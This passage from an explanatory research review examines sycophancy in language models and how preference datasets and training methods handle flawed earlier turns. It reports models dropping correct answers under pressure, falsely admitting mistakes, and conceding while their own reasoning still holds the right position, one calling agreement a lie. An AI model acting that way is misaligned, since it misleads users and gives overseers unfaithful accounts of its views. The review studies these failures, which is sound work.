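| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
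| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of factual questions on which the model never stated the right position, but leaving them out hardly changes the results. All four models resisted better on stereotypes than on facts, possibly because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to hold on to a fact.

Gemini did worst here but best in the medical test. The two studies differ in their models, subjects and kinds of pressure, so neither ranking shows how firm a developer's models are in general. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge in SPINE, which could have biased its own score. Its verdicts matched a human's on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

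The collapse rates in SPINE reflect a determined opponent rather than a typical user. Few real users would argue a point for 25 turns, and fewer would do it with a fresh argument each time. How the user argues also makes a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the factual questions by turn 5 when the user followed SYCON Bench's fixed script, compared with 50% when the user responded to what the model had said. SPINE's strict definition of collapse also misses some harmful concessions. For example, it didn't count a reply that said the user needn't believe a stereotype about an entire country but should act as if it were true.

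### Conceding while the reasoning disagrees

A model that gives in may have lost track of the right answer, or it may still have it but give a different one. To distinguish these cases, Tang and colleagues examined the four SPINE models that expose their written reasoning. They used Claude Fable 5 to check whether the reasoning still contained the correct position in the turn when the model gave in. On factual questions, it did in 83% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed without the correction.

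In many of these cases, the model could tell that the correction was false and accepted it anyway, so better knowledge wouldn't fix the problem. The evidence is limited because a fact can appear in a model's reasoning without determining the answer, and Sonnet 5 and Gemini didn't produce reasoning on every turn.

Models can also admit to mistakes they didn't make. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that short demands to acknowledge a mistake could get small Llama and Qwen models to admit to one even when they had answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly gave the time complexity of binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. When told to acknowledge its mistake, it agreed that it had made one, then gave a muddled answer that still included the correct time complexity.

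Such a reply is a false acknowledgement, though its final answer may still be right. A test that checks only the final answer can miss the false admission, and one that checks only for "I made a mistake" would count it as honest. Fixed tests can also understate the problem. A set of challenges from 2024 drew almost no false admissions from the same Llama and Qwen models, while messages tailored to each model drew them in roughly 20% to 50% of cases.

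### Which kinds of pressure work best

No single kind of pressure works best on every model. On 240 short moral dilemmas, Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who questioned the model's answer without offering another. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than usual after a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild question. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points after the opinion and 22 after the question. Neither objection moved Claude Opus 5. Across ten models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost uncorrelated with susceptibility to the other (−0.01). Insults moved models less than polite disagreement did.

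The content of the pressure matters too:

- **Emotional appeals.** In SPINE, the model's position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, 26% of appeals to credibility, 20% of faulty logical arguments and 22% of plain objections. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering.
- **Cited sources.** Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, found that simple rebuttals produced the most changes from wrong to right, while rebuttals with citations produced the most changes from right to wrong. Once a model had given in, it usually continued to do so.
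- **Numbers.** In Qu and colleagues' test, six wrong peers raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 16% to 63%, compared with a group of peers who disagreed among themselves. Giving one member of the divided group a title such as "team leader" raised it only to 21%.
- **Repetition.** *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text. Appeals to authority worked better than social pressure on first contact, and social pressure worked better when the user persisted.

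Six right peers raised the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 33% to 52%, a gain of 19 points, compared with the 47-point loss caused by wrong peers. Qu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The peers gave no explanations, and an answer alone may be enough to create doubt but not to help a model solve a problem it has failed. The questions that a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder.

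### When giving in is reasonable

A user who objects may know something the model doesn't, such as what is in their own files or which day their family is having dinner. Even on questions of general fact, an objection is some evidence of a mistake, because most users don't object at random. A model that never changed its answer after an objection would ignore this evidence.

Most of these tests remove that evidence by challenging answers regardless of whether they are right. Suppose instead that the DeepSeek-trained model gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them right, and the user objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. The user would then challenge 45 wrong answers and 19 right ones, so about 30% of the challenged answers would be right, well below the break-even accuracy of 60%. At its measured rates, the model would correct about 30 wrong answers and abandon about 8 right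 ones. If the user challenged all 1,000 answers, it would correct 33 and abandon 412. Whether the model's willingness to change helps therefore depends on how well the user chooses which answers to challenge.

So laboratory capitulation rates alone can't show how much harm a model does in ordinary use. That also depends on how often real users object to correct answers, which can't be determined from the logs of real conversations described earlier.

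The objection doesn't excuse everything the tests found. It makes sense for a model to give more weight to a user's view when its own is uncertain, and models do shift more in those cases. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same moral question 21 times to see how settled its answer was. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model's answers were divided. But in the three models most affected by such opinions, about half of the total effect came from questions on which all 21 answers had agreed. Uncertainty also doesn't explain a reply that concedes a point the model's own reasoning contradicts. And when a user repeats the same sentence four times, as in SYCON Bench's debates, the later repetitions add almost no evidence.

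The support a user gives for a correction should therefore matter more than how often or how firmly they object. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on four small open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When it was wrong, the researchers gave the model a reference note that supported the right answer, presented either neutrally or as something the user thought.

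| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected, neutral note | Wrong answers corrected, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

The two Llama models abandoned right answers without evidence more often than they corrected wrong answers when given evidence. Qwen3-8B shows that a model can resist unsupported pressure and still learn from evidence. All four models used the same information less when the user presented it as their own claim. This is odd for the Llama models and Gemma, which gave in to the user's unsupported suggestions at least half the time.

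The notes always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would also have done well. The test shows whether models use good evidence, but it doesn't show whether they would reject a misleading note.

Ma and colleagues also found that the model components involved in giving in to pressure overlapped substantially with those involved in learning from evidence. The directions in the hidden states that promoted the two behaviors were similar, so pushing a model away from one behavior tended to push it away from the other. This may help explain why training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at accepting valid corrections.

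## How do preference datasets come to contain flawed histories?

Flawed histories get into preference datasets because nobody corrects the earlier assistant turns. In some datasets, a person picks a wrong reply and the conversation continues from it. In others, a model writes new replies to fit between a user's old messages and makes errors of its own. Raters then usually judge only the last turn. Filters meant to remove unclear comparisons can also remove some where one reply repairs an error.

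Developers reveal little about the preference data they use to train their assistants, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) noted in *HelpSteer2*. The procedures used to build public datasets are easier to follow.

### Continuing from the chosen reply

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset was collected from live conversations. A paid worker writes a message, sees two replies, picks one and continues the conversation from there. A typical conversation produces about four comparisons.

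In about 118,000 comparisons, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Suppose a worker asks for the date of Thanksgiving in 2027, and one reply gives the 18th and the other gives the 25th, which is correct. If the worker picks the 25th, the conversation continues without the wrong reply. The error enters the history if both replies are wrong or if the worker prefers the wrong one. This can easily happen, since Bai and colleagues didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking and found that they often preferred replies with links that didn't work. If the worker picks the wrong date in the first of four comparisons, the error is in the history of the other three.

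Workers also rated how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers left out comparisons with the weakest preference. If both replies give the wrong date, the 18th, the worker may barely prefer one, and the researchers would leave out that comparison. But the conversation still has to continue from one of the replies, so the wrong date presumably stays in the histories of later comparisons.

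In another 44,000 comparisons, workers tried to provoke harmful replies (red-teaming) and continued the conversation from the more harmful of two replies. After the first comparison, the history therefore always contains a reply that the worker considered worse. A harmful reply isn't necessarily a factual error, but the effect on recovery is similar. If one reply retracts dangerous advice and the other adds to it, the worker continues from the one that adds to it. The retraction can count as the better reply in that pair, but the conversation never shows what should come after it.

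Bai and colleagues chose this method so that workers could fully explore how models go wrong. They later found that, because of it, their models never learned beyond the first turn how to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, such as explaining the problem and trying to change the user's mind. They planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

### Trees of replies written by volunteers

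In OpenAssistant, conversations can continue from rejected replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages produced with more than 13,500 volunteers. People submitted about 95% of the messages. Volunteers wrote one message at a time, as either the user or the assistant, so different people could write each turn of a conversation.

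The messages form trees. An opening question can have several replies, each reply can have its own follow-up, and any path from the opening question down to a message is a conversation. Other volunteers rank the replies to the same message, which gives preference pairs with the same history.

If one volunteer answers the Thanksgiving question with the 18th and another with the 25th, rankers should place the 25th higher, because the guidelines tell them to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. But the reply that says the 18th can still have follow-ups. Kilcher and colleagues trained one model only on the top-ranked conversations, which implies that other conversations include lower-ranked replies. OpenAssistant can therefore contain a flawed history even when the rankers caught the error.

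Moderation can have the opposite effect, because when moderators delete a message, they also delete everything below it, even if the later messages are fine. The researchers mention factual inaccuracy as a possible reason for deletion. If a moderator deletes the reply with the wrong date, this also removes the user's objection and the reply that fixed the plan, so the dataset loses a complete example of repair.

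Objections may also be rarer than in real use. Under the guidelines, volunteers playing the user are supposed to build on the topic with a sensible follow-up question, and they don't have to act on the answer. People also made most of the errors, which may differ from those a language model would make.

### Old user messages with new replies

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets start from conversations people had with ChatGPT. More than 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 come from ShareGPT, a site where users shared their chats. Wang and colleagues kept only the users' messages because ChatGPT's replies might have carried legal restrictions. About 29% of the samples have more than one turn, and a model had to fill in the missing replies in these.

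They built that model in stages:

1. They took a model with 22 billion parameters and trained it to follow instructions.
2. They showed it HH-RLHF conversations with the assistant's replies hidden and trained it to write them. The model could see all the user's messages in advance, including those that came after the missing reply.
3. They improved it with reinforcement learning. The reward model learned from OpenAssistant's trees, where it treated the reply that a conversation continued from as better than another reply to the same message.

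The third stage rewards replies that fit the rest of the conversation, whether or not they are right. If an OpenAssistant conversation continues from the 18th, the 18th is the preferred reply and the 25th is the rejected one.

For each missing turn, the finished model wrote 16 candidates, which the researchers ranked in three ways. One ranking used the reward model from the third stage. Another used a reward model trained on HH-RLHF to favor replies that were helpful and safe in general. The remaining ranking came from a model trained to write like a user. In the notation used earlier, where *h*ₜ is the history and *q*ₜ₊₁ is the user's next message, it scored each candidate *r* by

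log *P*(*q*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *r*),

which is higher when the candidate makes the user's next message more likely. The candidate with the best average rank became part of the history, and the process moved on to the next missing turn.

In the researchers' example, a user wants to calm a friend who is resigning from her job and then asks for a joke about resigning. The model wrote the reply between these two messages, and its advice included trying humor, which leads naturally to the request for a joke. The researchers say they aimed for a coherent conversation rather than the best possible reply at each turn.

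These aims conflict when the user's next message is a complaint. Suppose the user in an old log asked for a holiday plan and then wrote, "You left out the shopping list." A plan without a list fits that message better than a plan with one. As an invented illustration, suppose the plan without a list comes second and first in the two rankings for fit and sixth for helpfulness, while the complete plan comes ninth, fourteenth and first. The average ranks are

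(2 + 1 + 6) / 3 = 3 and (9 + 14 + 1) / 3 = 8,

so the incomplete plan wins. The procedure can therefore select a fault because the user later complains about it.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a related method for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has 40,476 samples. The users' messages come from ShareGPT and the larger, more recent WildChat-1M. The same 17 models wrote both the missing replies and the final ones. The paper doesn't mention ranking candidates by how well they fit the user's next message, but it refers readers to an earlier paper for details on how the team gathered prompts and replies.

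In both datasets, the model that wrote an earlier turn may differ from the models that wrote the final replies and from any assistant a developer later trains on the data. The errors in these histories are therefore mostly off-policy.

### When the complaint no longer fits

Replacing the assistant's replies while keeping the user's messages can change what those messages mean. This is an inference from the procedure, and the papers did not measure it. Suppose ChatGPT originally gave the date of an event as the 18th, and the user replied, "That's the wrong date." If the new reply gives the correct date, the 25th, the user's message becomes a false correction.

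| Original reply | New reply | User's next message | What the final replies have to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18th | 18th | "That's the wrong date." | A true correction |
| 18th | 25th | "That's the wrong date." | A false correction |
| 25th | 18th | "Now plan the week." | An error that nobody has mentioned |

In the second row, the best final reply keeps the 25th as the answer. A reply that apologizes and offers another date would have been reasonable in the original conversation but is wrong in the new one. Raters see only the new turns, so they cannot know that the complaint was about a different answer.

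HelpSteer2's rankings should prevent some of these mismatches, because two of the three favor replies that fit the user's later messages. They probably work better for visible faults than for factual ones. A model can detect a missing shopping list from the plan alone, but it needs the date of Thanksgiving to recognize that a user might object to "the 18th".

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that filling in replies for HelpSteer3-Preference can produce unnatural conversations, though they suggest these could make models more robust to users' mistakes. They read about a hundred conversations before the rating began and judged the problem too rare to be a major concern. But a hundred is a small sample for estimating a rare problem, since a mismatch in 2% of conversations would show up only about twice. Few of the hundred would contain complaints, so most couldn't show this mismatch.

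### What raters judge

Raters for both HelpSteer datasets are instructed to read the whole conversation but evaluate only the final assistant turn. If the conversation begins with nonsense, they should judge how well the final reply deals with it. A rater who notices an earlier error, such as a wrong date, can therefore favor the reply that fixes it, though raters may not notice the error.

The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines can count both for and against a reply that repairs an earlier error. When raters score coherence, they look for contradictions with earlier turns, including the assistant's, and any reply that changes the 18th to the 25th contains one. However, raters should give more weight to overall helpfulness and correctness than to coherence, so they should still prefer a repair if they recognize it as one. They can also mark that a reply should have addressed a mistake in the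 prompt, but only if the omission makes the reply confusing or misleading.

### Which repair cases the filters remove

Three to five people compare each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference. They choose a score from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They can also answer "neither response is valid" if both replies are so bad that picking a winner is pointless. The researchers then process the votes as follows:

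- If anyone answers "neither response is valid", they remove the sample.
- Otherwise, they keep the three votes that agree most with one another.
- If those three votes differ by more than 2 points, they remove the sample.
- They average the three votes and round to the nearest whole number. A result of 0 counts as a tie, which stays in the public dataset but isn't used to train reward models.

The first rule mainly affects pairs in which both replies build on the error. The guidelines reserve the option for serious problems, but a holiday plan for the wrong week could qualify. If each of *n* raters has an independent chance *p* of noticing the error and choosing this option, the sample is removed with probability

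1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 20%, the dataset loses 49% of these pairs with three raters and 67% with five. This does little harm, because neither reply corrects the error. But in the remaining pairs, no rater objected to the error strongly enough to exclude the pair, so the winning reply probably won for some other reason, such as clearer formatting.

The other rules affect pairs in which one reply repairs the error and the other doesn't. Since there's no score of 0, votes for different replies can be within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. Three votes that include both scores average one-third or minus one-third, which rounds to a tie. A pair can therefore be used to train a reward model only if all three remaining votes favor the same reply.

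The table applies these rules to invented votes on two replies. The first reply corrects the date, while the second builds on the wrong date. Raters who miss the error have a slight preference for the second reply.

| Raters who notice the error | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | −3, 1, 1 | Removed |
| 2 of 3 | −3, −3, 1 | Removed |
| 3 of 3 | −3, −3, −2 | The repair wins |
| 1 of 5 | −3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | The error wins |
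| 2 of 5 | −3, −3, 1, 1, 1 | The error wins |
| 3 of 5 | −3, −3, −2, 1, 1 | The repair wins |

With three raters, one person who misses the error can cause an example of repair to be dropped from the dataset. With five, if only one or two raters catch the error, the filter discards their votes as outliers, and the reply that keeps the error becomes the preferred one. Discarding outliers works well when the outlying raters are careless, but when spotting an error requires checking a calendar, the careful raters may be the outliers.

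Pairs in which both replies repair the error can also drop out of the dataset as ties. If both fix the date and the flights equally well, raters still have to choose one, and they may split over slight preferences. Such a pair would provide little evidence about whether to repair the error, but it could have shown which kind of repair people prefer.

For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons of the replies in HelpSteer2 and applied similar filters. They dropped 10% of the samples for disagreement and 22% as ties, leaving 7,118 pairs. They say they excluded individual "neither response is valid" votes, which is a milder rule than removing the whole sample. These figures don't show how many of the dropped samples involved repair.

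### How common flawed histories are

Wang and colleagues report that some HelpSteer2 conversations still contain inconsistencies, contradictions or generally unhelpful assistant replies. They don't consider this a major problem, because raters can still judge the final reply in context. They found these cases by reading several of the completed conversations, a check that could easily miss a fluent reply with the wrong date.

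The final replies averaged 2.96 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means mostly accurate with a little information missing. This is a rough clue to the accuracy of the filled-in replies, which nobody rated this way. They may well be less accurate, because they were chosen partly for fit.

Even a low error rate adds up over a conversation. If each assistant turn contains an error with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, a history with *m* assistant turns is flawed with probability

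1 − (1 − *e*)ᵐ.

HelpSteer2's figures imply that its longer conversations have at least three earlier assistant turns on average. As an illustration, with three earlier turns (*m* = 3), 14% of histories would be flawed if 5% of assistant turns contained an error, and 27% would be flawed if 10% did. Errors tend to lead to more errors, which would concentrate them in fewer conversations.

Developers can reuse the same histories when they train the assistant with the reward model, as Bai and colleagues and HelpSteer3-Preference both did. A flawed history then affects both what the reward model learns and which situations the assistant is trained on.

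### Rating every turn

Raters can also score the earlier turns. For *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, people rated individual turns and then the whole conversation. They also wrote critiques and suggested improvements. If an assistant gives the wrong date in its second turn and corrects it in its fourth, raters can mark down only the second.

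The conversations also avoid mismatched complaints, because models playing the user wrote each follow-up in response to the answer before it. But before the rating began, Chen and colleagues filtered the conversations for quality, coherence and diversity, which probably removed many with serious errors, including some in which the assistant later recovered. People rated nine qualities, including awareness of context and consistency with earlier turns, but none is specifically about correcting an earlier mistake.

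Rating whole conversations takes more work than rating single turns, and a 2025 study suggests that models can't yet replace the people who do it. The models it tested as judges agreed with human raters about 60% of the time on single turns and much less often on whole conversations.

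## What can two final replies with the same flawed history teach?

A model can learn to repair an error from two final replies to the same flawed history, but only if one reply repairs the error, the other doesn't, and the rater prefers the repair. This comparison can't teach the model to avoid the error, because both replies come after it. Comparing whole conversations penalizes the error, but it can also penalize a good repair.

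### Why the earlier error costs nothing

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one item beats another. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it by giving each item a positive strength *p*. Item 1 beats item 2 with probability *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂), so an item three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Writing each strength as an exponential, *p* = *e*ʳ, makes the result depend only on the difference between two scores. For replies *y*₁ and *y*₂ to the history *h*,

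*P*(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*h*, *y*₁) − *r*(*h*, *y*₂)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵗ).

Here *r*(*h*, *y*) is the reward model's score for reply *y* after history *h*. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Now suppose the score includes a penalty *c*(*h*) for anything wrong in the history, and *g*(*h*, *y*) is the rest of the score. The difference between the two replies is

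[*c*(*h*) + *g*(*h*, *y*₁)] − [*c*(*h*) + *g*(*h*, *y*₂)] = *g*(*h*, *y*₁) − *g*(*h*, *y*₂).

A penalty for an error in the shared history cancels out when raters compare two final replies. If two replies in the Thanksgiving conversation score 2 and 1, raters pick the first 73% of the time. Taking 5 points off both for the wrong date in the history gives −3 and −4, and raters still pick the first 73% of the time. Their choices therefore can't show whether the penalty should be 5 points, 50 or none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any term that depends only on the prompt cancels in this way, and in a conversation the prompt is the whole history.

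The other term, *g*(*h*, *y*), doesn't cancel. Whether a reply corrects the 18th to the 25th depends on both the reply and the history, so the reward model can learn to score that correction highly.

The cancellation also means that scores for replies to different histories aren't comparable. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that such comparisons are meaningful only when similar comparisons in the training data connect the items. Final-turn pairs never compare replies to different histories. A reward model may still score conversations with errors lower, but that difference comes from how the network generalizes, since no rater judged it.

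Even a correct penalty would make no difference if the assistant then trained on fixed histories, because the assistant can't change them and the same replies would remain the best ones. The penalty would matter if the assistant wrote the earlier turns itself during training and received a reward for the whole conversation. A separate pair can also penalize the error. In HH-RLHF, for example, workers compared replies at every turn, so the pair for the first turn could favor the 25th over the 18th.

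### The same result without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the usual aim of earning high scores while staying close to a reference model, which is normally the assistant as it was before this training. The best policy for that aim is

π(*y* | *h*) = π_ref(*y* | *h*) · exp(*r*(*h*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*h*),

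where β sets how strongly the assistant must stay close to the reference, and *Z*(*h*) makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

*r*(*h*, *y*) = β log[π(*y* | *h*) / π_ref(*y* | *h*)] + β log *Z*(*h*).

Computing *Z*(*h*) would require a sum over every possible reply. But *Z*(*h*) depends only on the history, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one reply's score from the other's, as the penalty did above. DPO then compares how much more or less likely each reply has become relative to the reference model. Each training step is meant to raise this measure for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Lambert notes that in practice both replies can become less likely, with the rejected one falling further. The step doesn't directly target the probability of the assistant's earlier wrong date, though any change to a network can affect that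 probability indirectly.

When feedback covers only one reply, as a thumbs-down does, there is no second reply's score to subtract. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) shows that the term that depends only on the conversation history then stays in the formula, so training must estimate it.

Developers usually mask the earlier turns, meaning they leave them out of the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. In principle, masking makes no difference in DPO, because the probability of a whole conversation is the probability of its history times the probability of the final reply given that history, so the shared history cancels again. Masking matters more in variants such as SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over the length of the text instead of adding them up, so an unmasked history would not cancel exactly if the replies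 differed in length.

The choice of which turns to train on matters most in ordinary fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate the turns included in the loss. Lambert describes two common choices for conversations, training on only the final assistant turn or on every assistant turn. If an assistant gives a date as the 18th and later corrects it to the 25th, training on every turn would teach the model to make the mistake as well as to correct it.

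Masking the history prevents the assistant from learning to imitate the wrong date. The assistant still reads the date as input and learns how to reply after it, so it can learn to repair an error.

### What comparing whole conversations rewards

Suppose one assistant gives the right date for Thanksgiving and plans the week, while another gives the wrong date, notices two turns later and fixes everything. Most people would prefer the first conversation, so a method that compares whole conversations would count the second assistant's repair as part of a losing conversation.

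Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, describe this problem for agents that work over many turns and receive one score at the end. They divide the score into parts. Let *R* be the final score and μ the average over all conversations. *V* is the score to expect given the history before a turn, and *Q* is the score to expect once the assistant has also taken that turn. Then

*R* − μ = (*R* − *Q*) + (*Q* − *V*) + (*V* − μ).

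The first part is luck in later turns, the second is what this turn contributed, and the third is the effect of the earlier turns.

As an invented example, suppose users rate conversations from 0 to 10 and the average is 8. Conversations with a wrong date average 3, but a full repair raises the expected rating to 7, and this conversation gets a 7. For the turn with the repair,

7 − 8 = (7 − 7) + (7 − 3) + (3 − 8) = 0 + 4 − 5 = −1.

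The repair gained four points, but training on the overall result would make the repair less likely. If the assistant instead produces several continuations of the same flawed conversation, they all start from *V* = 3. The earlier five-point loss affects them equally, so comparing them shows the benefit of the repair.

RTPO uses such continuations. It branches from a shared history, runs each branch to the end, and trains only on the turn where the branches separate. Because each branch runs to the end, the comparison includes the later benefits of a repair, which a rater judging a final-turn pair has to anticipate. On tasks for tool-using agents, RTPO outperformed methods that train on whole runs by 21.5% and other turn-level methods by 10.8%. RTPO also changes the training in other ways, so the shared histories may explain only part of the gain.

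A reward model can learn something about repair from comparisons of whole conversations. Suppose error-free conversations beat unrepaired ones 95% of the time but beat repaired ones only 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a repaired conversation would then beat an unrepaired one 89% of the time, even if no rater compared the two. But the reward model can learn this only if the data contain enough repaired conversations.

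Comparing stretches of several turns can also work better than comparing single turns when success depends on more than one reply. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on simulated social tasks such as negotiation. When the trained models talked to copies of themselves, they averaged 7.95 out of 10 for reaching their goals with single-turn pairs, about 8.3 with two whole-conversation methods, and 8.56 with the SDPO method, which compares short segments.

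To build its pairs, SDPO uses GPT-4o to find the turn where a conversation went wrong, then generates five new versions from the history before that turn. Because these versions start before the error, they train the model to avoid it. Training the model to repair the error would require versions that start just after it.

Comparing whole conversations also complicates the mathematics, because they can have different numbers of turns. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) shows that the normalizing term then doesn't cancel directly, and adjusts for length to remove it. SDPO avoids the problem by comparing segments with equal numbers of turns. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) instead uses preferences about whole conversations to improve the assistant's choices separately at each point.

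### How many pairs show the contrast

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 final-turn pairs, 10% have a flawed history. Each reply to a flawed history has an independent 10% chance of repairing the error.

| Kind of pair | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No error in the history | 10,000 × 0.9 | 9,000 |
| Flawed history, neither reply repairs it | 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 810 |
| Flawed history, one reply repairs it | 1,000 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 180 |
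| Flawed history, both replies repair it | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 10 |

Only 180 pairs, or 1.8% of the dataset, contain one reply that repairs the error and one that doesn't. In another 810 pairs, both replies build on the error, and the rater picks the better one. Lambert points out that the chosen reply in a preference pair is often better than the alternative without being correct.

If the 10,000 comparisons were instead between independent whole conversations, with the same rates, 1,800 of them would have an error in exactly one conversation and 100 would have an error in both. Only 18 of those 100 would compare a repair with a failure to repair. Comparing replies that share a history therefore gives ten times as many direct comparisons about repair.

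The raters' choices determine what the 180 pairs teach. Suppose a rater notices the error with probability *n* and then always chooses the repair. A rater who misses it chooses the repairing reply only 40% of the time, perhaps because it spends space on a correction that seems unnecessary. The share of labels that favor repair is

*n* + 0.4(1 − *n*) = 0.4 + 0.6*n*.

| Raters who notice the error | Labels for repair | Labels against | Score advantage for repair |
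|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 126 | 54 | +0.85 |
| 16.7% | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 10% | 83 | 97 | −0.16 |
| 0% | 72 | 108 | −0.41 |

The last column is the Bradley–Terry score difference that best fits the labels. When half the raters notice the error, the data favor repair. When only one in ten does, they turn slightly against it. The break-even rate comes from setting the share to one-half:

0.4 + 0.6*n* = 0.5, so *n* = 1/6.

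The break-even rate depends heavily on the assumptions. If raters who miss the error choose the repairing reply only 30% of the time, 29% of raters must notice the error for the labels to split evenly. If raters who miss the error choose the repairing reply 40% of the time, as before, but those who notice it choose that reply only 80% of the time, the break-even rate is 25%.

Rarity doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of the 180 pairs, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the assistant currently ranks incorrectly. Pairs lose influence as the assistant learns them. However, the same weighting applies to mislabeled pairs, including the 54 in the first row that oppose repair.

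### Increasing the number of useful pairs

One way to get more contrasts is to take the two replies from different models. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues did this with a pool of models that included the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4. If one model repairs errors with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, the share of flawed histories that produce a contrast is

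*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.05, the share is 50%, compared with 18% when both rates are 10%. Part of that increase comes from more frequent repair overall, since two models that each repaired 27.5% of errors, the average of *p* and *q*, would give 40%.

Some developers go further and label a reply as preferred or rejected according to which model wrote it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pairs of conversations that differ only in the last turn. In some pairs, the preferred reply comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The developers kept the earlier turns the same to avoid ambiguity about which conversation was better.

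With the invented rates of 50% and 5%, this method would produce 475 labels for repair and 25 against it from 1,000 flawed histories, even if nobody noticed the errors. But if both models repaired errors equally often, the labels would balance out. This could happen, since *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that larger models were no better at withstanding errors in their history.

The two models also differ in many other ways. Zhao notes that if the rejected replies are all obviously bad, a model trained on them may learn coarse differences and miss subtle ones such as truthfulness. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training Qwen2-1.5B on pairs from five fixed combinations of a stronger and a weaker model raised its average benchmark score by 0.55 points, while training on a mixed dataset raised it by 3.18.

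Such pairs can also teach unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can spread through data on neutral subjects. A model that learned this habit might accept more false corrections.

The Olmo 3 developers also limited the difference in length between the two replies to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, so that the model wouldn't just learn to write longer replies. This limit could exclude some pairs, because a reply that explains a mistake and rewrites a week's plan may be much longer than one that only adds a shopping list.

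Another option is to sample more replies from the same model. With *k* replies, the chance of getting at least one that repairs the error and one that doesn't is

1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

When *p* = 0.1, the chance of getting both a reply that repairs the error and one that doesn't rises from 18% with two replies to 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. But if developers pair the replies at random, only 18% of the pairs will show this contrast, so they have to identify the repairs and pair them with replies that don't repair the error. When *p* = 0.01, even sixteen replies contain both kinds only 15% of the time, so this method works worst for models that rarely repair their errors, which need the training most.

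Developers can also choose flawed histories deliberately. If all 10,000 pairs had one, the number of contrasts would rise from 180 to 1,800. But if raters noticed only 10% of errors, they would favor the reply that repairs the error in about 828 contrasts and the other reply in about 972. The assistant would then learn more reliably to leave errors uncorrected, unless the developers also told raters where the errors were. The dataset would also need histories without errors, or the assistant might learn to find a mistake in every conversation.

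In *AskToAct*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted errors in training conversations, but used ordinary fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. Their assistant asks for missing details before it uses a tool such as a ride-booking service. The researchers inserted a poor question and a correction into each of 1,565 conversations, then masked the poor question so that Llama-2-7B would learn only the correction.

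In a test on 100 requests, the assistant failed to clarify 27% of missing details, compared with 34% after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. But imprecise questions rose from 7% to 15% of turns, and irrelevant ones from 8% to 12%. The researchers attribute these increases to extra turns from attempts at self-correction. The test counted the assistant's errors, so it doesn't show how often the assistant repaired them.

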